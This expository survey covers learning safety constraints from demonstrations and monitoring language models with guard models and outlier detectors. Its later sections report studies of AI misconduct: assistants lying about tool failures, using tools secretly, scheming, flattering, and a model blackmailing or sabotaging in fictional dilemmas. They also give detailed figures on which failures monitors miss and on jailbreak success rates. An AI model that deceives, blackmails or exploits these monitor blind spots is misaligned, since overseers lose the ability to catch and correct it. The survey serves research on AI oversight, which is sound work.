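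Scobee and Sastry found that their method can miss real constraints and infer false ones. In a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the demonstrators would almost never have made that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method marked only some of the obstacle's cells, and it also marked three cells outside the obstacle.

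### Which constraints the demonstrations determine

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe every assignment of costs consistent with an optimal demonstrator. If an action that the demonstrator never takes would have earned more reward, it must have a higher cost than the demonstrator's own behavior. Otherwise, they assign it no extra cost. The first rule follows from the demonstrations, but the second is a convention, which *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains by the field's aim of finding the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the behavior. After the first demonstration in the grid, this convention would treat the forbidden cell in row 4 as acceptable.

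The opposite error, inferring a constraint that forbids too much, is also common. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that if the learner's policy has some randomness, it eventually visits every reachable state. The constraint that best separates the learner from the demonstrator then forbids every state the demonstrator did not visit. They reduce this problem by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints.

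They also give a condition under which demonstrations determine the exact numerical cost of every combination of state and action. The condition requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations, which is 48 for a grid with 12 cells and four moves. The constraint must also limit each expert's reward, and no expert's behavior can be a mixture of the others'. Two demonstrations were enough in the example above only because each cell was either acceptable or forbidden, with no costs in between. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as unrealistic for most problems and aim instead for a policy that is at least as safe as the expert's.

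Even demonstrations of every possible task may not separate the forbidden states from those in which it is too late to avoid them. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If it cannot swerve, a careful driver never goes that fast with a wall less than 40 meters ahead. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that avoiding only the forbidden states leads to the same optimal behavior as also avoiding every state from which failure is inevitable. With ideal data and training, the learned constraint is the larger set, which includes both kinds of state.

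Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned forbidden region was larger for a car with weak controls than for an agile one, and in both cases it resembled the set of states where a crash was inevitable. A constraint learned from the less agile car would therefore restrict the agile one unnecessarily. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several systems and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid.

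### Applying the constraints to a new reward

A learner can simplify the problem by treating a constraint as a correction to the reward, so that forbidden actions become merely unattractive. Yue and colleagues prove that this lowers the limit on the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. For γ = 0.9, the factor is 100.

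However, the correction may stop working when the reward changes. In the grid, any penalty above 2 for entering the middle cell of row 2 explains the four-step detour. If the learner settles on a penalty of 3 and the task then becomes urgent, so that each step reduces the reward by 5, the shortcut saves 10, which outweighs the penalty. A separate constraint would still forbid the cell. Yue and colleagues prove that transferred constraints keep policies safe in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, while differences in reward or in how the system moves can cancel a transferred correction. Neither approach protects against the forbidden cell in row 4 if the learner has seen only the first task.

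### Generated violations and mixed demonstrations

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate implied violations without knowing in advance how the system moves. They train a model of its movement on the demonstrations, then randomly change short stretches of the demonstrator's actions and simulate the outcomes. They treat a changed version as a violation if its reward, including an estimate of later reward, is higher than the original's.

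If the demonstrator is optimal and both the movement model and the estimate of later reward are exact, every such version provably breaks a constraint in at least one step, though not necessarily in every step. In training, the method raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch, so it can also mark acceptable steps as violations.

ICSDICE receives the same demonstrations as the new method, plus unlabeled behavior that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Every method's forbidden region was the highest-scoring 15% of positions, so the difference reflects where the regions were, not how large they were.

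The test on five simulated robots was harder. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 demonstrated steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of unlabeled mixed behavior. Robots trained with the new method's constraints still committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot with a limit on its position, the new method led to 15 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE. The unlabeled behavior was therefore less useful here than violations inferred from the reward, but labeled violations might have worked better.

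Labels for mixed demonstrations often apply to a whole sequence instead of a single step. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from sequences marked as "non-preferred" and predicts which steps are risky using multiple-instance learning, a technique for learning from labels on groups of examples. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from the same kind of data, and was robust in its experiments when some of the non-preferred sequences were not high-cost. Neither method requires a known reward, so in principle both can learn about a forbidden action that would have gained the demonstrator nothing, provided the data include a violation of that kind.

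Another option is positive-unlabeled learning. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats the demonstrations as acceptable examples and the learner's own trial behavior as unlabeled data. Because the learner pursues reward, the violations in its trial behavior are mostly ones that increase reward.

### The convex hull of safe demonstrations

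Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, learn constraints without inferring violations. They assume that the demonstrations are safe and that the learner can measure the relevant features of behavior, such as speed or distance to other cars. For each demonstrated policy π, they compute the vector **f**(π) of expected feature totals, with later steps counting for less. Each hidden constraint must be linear in these totals, with the form φ · **f**(π) ≤ *b* for unknown weights φ and limit *b*.

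A new policy counts as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, with nonnegative weights λ<sub>i</sub> that sum to 1. For any hidden constraint,

φ · Σ λ<sub>i</sub>**f**(π<sub>i</sub>) = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(φ · **f**(π<sub>i</sub>)) ≤ Σ λ<sub>i</sub>*b* = *b*,

so the new policy also satisfies it. The accepted set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, which is their closure when the candidates are convex sets. The argument requires neither the demonstrators' rewards nor optimal demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is certain to be safe, because the hidden constraints could coincide with the faces of the hull.

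In tests on 10 × 10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells, the method produced safe policies even when the goals changed or the agent's moves became more reliable than in training. Methods that inferred a reward or a penalty from the demonstrations broke the constraints, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. Copying the best demonstrated policy was safe with new goals but not when the effects of moves changed.

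In a driving simulator, the method learned constraints from cars turning left or right at an intersection, and the car was then rewarded for going straight. Every policy the method found inside the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car stopped before the intersection and stayed there.

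Standing still is an extreme example of how conservative the method is. Suppose the only feature is average speed, the true limit is 60 km/h, and the demonstrators average between 40 and 50 km/h. The hull excludes 55 km/h, even though that speed is acceptable. It also excludes 35 km/h, because the demonstrations are consistent with a minimum speed of 40 km/h.

Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only replay earlier behavior and may do very badly on a new task. This is true when the reward is linear in the same features and the environment is unchanged, because a linear function on a convex hull reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration.

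More demonstrations reduce the loss, but the number needed can be large. Lindner and colleagues assume that demonstrators are optimal for linear rewards drawn from the same distribution as the new reward. They bound how many demonstrations are enough for the hull to contain the best safe policy for the new reward with a given probability. For a probability of 95%, the bound is about 350 demonstrations if the true safe set has four corners, like a rectangle, and about 203,000 if it has 1,024 corners, like a box in 10 dimensions.

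### When a feature is missing

The guarantee fails if the hidden constraint depends on something the features do not measure. Suppose the hidden constraint is a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the demonstrators obey it and average 30 to 50 km/h. A new policy that spends half its time at 80 km/h and the other half parked averages 40 km/h. If average speed is the only feature, this policy is inside the hull, so the learner accepts it. More demonstrations do not help, since they can only enlarge the hull.

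Adding the share of time spent above 60 km/h as a feature solves the problem. That share is zero in every demonstration, so it is zero throughout the hull, and the learner rejects the new policy. The learner only has to measure the feature and needs no prior information that it matters.

Each feature a developer includes also adds restrictions, which is a reason not to include every available one. If radio use is among the features and no demonstrator ever turned on the radio, the learner must keep it off. The learner cannot distinguish this restriction from the speed limit using the demonstrations alone, because they show only that nobody turned on the radio and nobody exceeded the limit.

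## Guard models and outlier detectors for language models

Developers who monitor a language model rarely choose the monitor's input features by hand. A neural network turns each conversation into a list of numbers, and the monitor treats the list as a point in the behavior space. If two conversations map to the same point, no monitor that uses only the point can accept one and reject the other.

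The numbers are usually either *activations*, the values a language model computes internally as it reads the text, or an *embedding*, the output of a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

A *guard model* learns to flag unsafe conversations from examples labeled safe or unsafe, so it depends on known violations. An *outlier detector* learns from ordinary conversations and flags any that differ from them, harmful or not. Like a density level set, it treats typical behavior as acceptable.

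### A test with seven unseen failures

Feng and colleagues trained guard models on about 85,000 labeled conversations and tested them on the seven kinds of failure they had held out of training. A separate language model checked samples of the conversations to see whether these failures had leaked into the training data. It found each failure's defining property in at least 92.8% of the sampled test conversations for that failure and in at most 7.8% of the sampled training conversations. Most of the training matches were mistakes by the checking model.

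Each monitor scores every conversation. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 1% of familiar harmless conversations, then measured recall, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

A guard built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, caught 90.8% of familiar failures and an average of 31.3% across the seven unseen kinds. Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar failures.

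The guard caught the fewest violations when the assistant lied about tools that had failed (0.6%), used tools secretly (2.8%) or wrote insecure code (0.0%). Rejecting 1% of conversations at random would catch about 1% of each kind, so the guard did worse than chance on two of the three. In training, tool calls had always succeeded and carried a safe label, so the guard apparently learned to treat a tool call as a sign of safety. A classifier that has learned a density ratio can make the same kind of mistake far from its training data.

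### Mahalanobis distance and perplexity

Feng and colleagues added two outlier detectors to the guard. One fits a normal distribution to the activations of safe training conversations, with mean *m* and covariance matrix *S*. It scores a new conversation with activations *h* by its *Mahalanobis distance*,

*D*(*h*) = √((*h* − *m*)<sup>T</sup> *S*<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *m*)).

Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. If one number has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated number has a standard deviation of 10, a change of 10 units is a distance of 10 for the first but only 1 for the second. The points within a given distance form an ellipsoid, so the accepted set is bounded.

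The ellipsoid is a weak detector in high dimensions, for the same reason as the ball in the running example. Suppose a conversation has 4,096 activations that follow a normal distribution. At a false rejection rate of 1%, a new kind of failure with the same spread would have to be centered about 15 standard deviations from the mean for the ellipsoid to catch half of its cases. A detector that measured only along the direction of the shift would catch half of them at 2.3 standard deviations.

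The other detector uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *T* tokens, it is usually defined as

exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*<sub>t</sub> ),

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the model gave to token *t* after reading the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations and treated high perplexity as a warning sign.

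A limit on perplexity also limits how many texts the monitor can accept. A 1,000-token text with a perplexity of at most 4 has a probability of at least 4<sup>−1,000</sup>. Since probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, at most 4<sup>1,000</sup> (about 10<sup>602</sup>) of the roughly 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible texts of that length can meet this limit.

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can miss a short anomaly in a long conversation. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. The perplexity rises to 2.7 if 10 of the tokens instead have probability 0.001, and to 4.5 if 100 of them instead have probability 0.1. A lie about a tool may affect only a few words, so it may raise perplexity less than flattery, which affects the wording of a whole answer.

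### Combining the scores

The combined score is

*S*<sub>guard</sub> + λ*S*<sub>outlier</sub>,

where λ is the largest weight that does not lower recall on familiar failures. This choice uses no examples of the unseen failures.

Adding a Mahalanobis detector does not always make the combined accepted set bounded. Suppose the guard's score is a linear function of the same activations, as with an ordinary classifier head. In the direction where the guard's score falls fastest, each unit of Mahalanobis distance lowers that score by its standard deviation on the safe conversations and raises the outlier term by λ. The accepted set is therefore bounded only if λ exceeds that standard deviation. With a smaller λ, the monitor accepts very strange conversations if the guard gives them a low enough score.

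The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B, with averages recalculated to exclude the familiar failures:

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
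| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

With the familiar failures included, the two detectors together raise the average modestly, from 38.8% to 45.7%. Letting the guard alone reject 2% of familiar harmless conversations instead of 1% raises the same average to 44.1%.

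The detectors helped most with failures that the guard already caught fairly often. No combination in the table reached 10% on the three kinds that the guard almost always missed.

Other monitors did no better overall. Taking the highest score from five guards did not help because their scores were closely correlated, and this method caught an average of 29.5% of unseen failures. A model that graded conversations against written principles averaged 13.6%, but it caught 14.7% of secret tool use, more than any other monitor based on Gemma 2 9B.

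Adding outlier detectors sometimes let a small guard model match a much larger one. A guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caught 29.9% of unseen failures with both detectors, while one built on the 32-billion-parameter version caught 28.5% without them. This did not hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter guard caught 27.4% with both detectors and the 27-billion-parameter guard caught 32.9% without them. Adding both detectors to the larger Gemma guard raised its rate only to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

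### The choice of representation

The Mahalanobis detector worked well with only one of the six representations that Feng and colleagues tried. It raised average recall on unseen failures from 31.3% to 38.1% when it used the guard's own activations at the last token. Average recall stayed between 31.9% and 33.4% when the activations were averaged over all tokens or came from the model before guard training. Guard training concentrates evidence about safety at the last token, which may explain the difference.

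This training can also discard information. When the researchers plotted the two main directions of variation in a guard's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with extreme flattery or attempts to control the user lay near the same line, although the guard had trained on neither. The researchers suggest that the guard had lost distinctions that did not matter for its training labels. Deep SVDD can lose information similarly when it maps different behaviors to the same point.

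They also report that the Mahalanobis detector helped most with failures far from the line, such as insecure code and lies about tools. This is true of relative gains, but the guard alone had caught almost none of these failures. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model shown in the plot, recall rose by only 3.2 percentage points on insecure code, compared with 22.2 points on jailbreaks.

Uehara and colleagues trained half-space classifiers on activations from several layers and found that accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model and about 8 points between models. Later layers tended to work better in models trained to follow instructions. These results concern known harms, so they do not show which layer is best for detecting new ones.

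### More varied violations

Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. For each of the seven kinds of failure, they trained a new guard with the other six kinds added to its training data. On Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the kind left out rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a larger gain than the outlier detectors gave. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

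Some of this gain may come from similarity between the failures, since two of the seven involve deception about tools. As a control, the researchers trained separate guards, each on one extra kind of failure. They counted a conversation as caught if any guard flagged it, excluding the guard trained on that conversation's kind of failure. This method caught an average of 47.0%, so they concluded that variety helps with some failures but not reliably.

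The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each guard in the control could reject a different 1% of familiar harmless conversations, so the six together could reject up to 6%. The single guard trained on all six kinds rejected only 1%.

### Harmless novelty

An outlier detector also flags unfamiliar harmless behavior. Feng and colleagues measured this by machine-translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone rejected none of them. The rejection rate rose to 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance, and 97.8% with both.

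A small amount of unfamiliar use can therefore cause most of the false rejections. Suppose 5% of harmless conversations are in a new language, and the monitor rejects 98.4% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false rejection rate is 5.9%, and more than four fifths of the falsely rejected conversations are in the new language.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data. The rejection rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures did not change. So a developer who notices a new kind of harmless input can correct the detector with a few examples, but someone first has to check that the input is harmless.

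The test included no harmful conversations in Swahili. A guard that couldn't understand Swahili at all might also have accepted every harmless conversation. The 20 examples make Swahili look familiar to the outlier detector, so after the correction, detecting harmful Swahili conversations may depend on the guard.

### Learning from safe text alone

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, dispense with known violations altogether. They argue that safety should come from a description of acceptable use instead of a growing list of harms, which is the opposite of the via negativa argument. Their method, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts:

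1. Convert each text into three embeddings, using three different models, and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. For each embedding, compute four features that describe how close the text is to a reference set of safe texts.
3. Fit a one-class support vector machine, or a mixture of normal distributions, to the resulting 12 features of safe texts.
4. Flag any text whose features are unusual.

All scaled embeddings lie on a sphere, so every accepted set is bounded, and boundedness alone gives no protection. It is more useful to measure how much of the sphere the method accepts.

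Two of the four features use a ball around each reference text, with a radius equal to the distance to its *k*-th nearest reference text. They measure whether the new text falls in any of these balls, and in how many. The other two use a ball around the new text, with a radius equal to the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbor in the batch under test. They measure whether this ball contains any reference texts, and what share of the reference texts it contains.

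A text's score can therefore depend on what else is in the batch. If one harmful prompt arrives among ordinary ones, its neighbors in the batch are far away, so its ball is large and may contain many safe reference texts. If it arrives with hundreds of similar prompts, the ball is small and may contain none, which makes the same prompt look more unusual. Benchmarks often contain many similar harmful prompts, so they could make the method look better at finding rare attacks than it is.

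Ganguly and colleagues lower the threshold until the method catches 95% of the harmful texts, then report the share of safe texts that it rejects. An operator could not set this threshold without a representative sample of harmful texts. The table compares the support vector version of T3 with the best other method in their results:

| Benchmark | T3: safe texts rejected | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
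| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (unsafe conversations) | 87.6% | 72.7% |

T3 did best on offensive posts and hate speech, but the harmful texts in these tests also differ from the safe prompts in style. Each test took its harmful texts from the benchmark and its safe texts from the general collection of prompts that also supplied the training data. A method could score well by distinguishing social media posts from requests to an assistant, without recognizing harm.

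In the tests in specialized fields, a high AUROC can also reflect topic alone. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random safe one. T3 had an AUROC of 0.995 on policy violations involving code and 0.998 on those involving human resources. In another test, nearly every method separated mathematics, the familiar topic, from outliers such as philosophy and cooking, although neither group was harmful.

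Ganguly and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected answers from the same collection, and every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. They blame the data, because the answers marked as safe contained a lot of toxic language. T3 did better on a set of harmful requests disguised as students' questions, rejecting only 4.4% of safe texts when it caught 95% of the harmful requests. This suggests that T3 can detect more than crude differences in topic, though the disguise may itself have a recognizable style.

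### Why the language results differ

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works across languages after training only on safe English text. On translated toxic prompts in 14 languages, the support vector version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982. They conclude that harmful content has a geometric signature that does not depend on language.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that Mahalanobis distance rejects nearly all harmless Swahili, because the two studies measured different things. Ganguly and colleagues compared harmful texts in each language with safe texts from the same general collection as before. Their German test had no matching set of harmless German texts, so a detector that rejected everything in German would score almost perfectly on it.

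T3 may still handle languages better than the Mahalanobis detector did. Multilingual embedding models often place a text close to its translation, so harmless German text could land near harmless English text. The guard's activations, by contrast, came from a model fine-tuned to classify mostly English conversations. Ganguly and colleagues avoid fine-tuning because they think it breaks up the natural clusters of text, but Feng and colleagues got their best Mahalanobis results from fine-tuned activations. Testing T3 on harmless text in each language would show whether it transfers to other languages or just rejects them.

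### Whether the safety polytope is bounded

Chen and colleagues use an encoder that produces 16,384 nonnegative features *f*. Their method accepts a text if φ<sub>k</sub> · *f* ≤ ξ<sub>k</sub> for every learned half-space *k*, where φ<sub>k</sub> is a list of weights and ξ<sub>k</sub> is a threshold.

Because no feature can be negative, the condition for half-spaces to enclose a region is simpler here. A nonempty region is bounded exactly when some combination of the half-spaces' weight vectors, with nonnegative multipliers, has a positive total for every feature.

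One half-space with only positive weights would therefore be enough to bound the region, while 60 half-spaces could leave it unbounded if none of them gives a positive weight to a particular feature. That feature could then grow forever without causing a rejection. Training makes this plausible, because it penalizes half-spaces that reject safe texts and never requires a positive weight on the features common in those texts. Wendel's theorem implies that the region would almost certainly be unbounded if the weights had random signs, because there are far more features than half-spaces.

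The polytope is thus probably unbounded in the feature space, though this is harmless if no real text lies far along an unlimited direction.

The experiments give more direct evidence of protection. In them, accuracy on labeled examples was a poor guide to how well a method worked as a defense. For Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network of similar size classified labeled examples more accurately than the polytope did (97.3% versus 91.2%). But when Chen and colleagues used each to correct the model's activations while it generated text, the polytope reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 0.4%, while the neural network reduced it only to 27.1%.

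The researchers tested the polytope against an attack that adapts to its target and that they had kept out of training. The polytope cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 2% on Llama2-7B and from 100% to 14% on Ministral-8B, but the rate stayed at 100% on Qwen2-1.5B.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A developer can also train the model itself to behave acceptably in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotage.

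Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem by improving the test score without changing much else.

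A different data set worked better. In it, the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

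Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents looked nothing like the tests. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging evidence that a model can behave well in situations unlike its training examples, but the audits still cover only situations that a person or program has generated.

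Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how much this extension can depend on training that comes before the examples. They trained models on documents about a written specification of good behavior, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could learn different values if their documents described different specifications. In version-space terms, the same examples fit more than one candidate, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.
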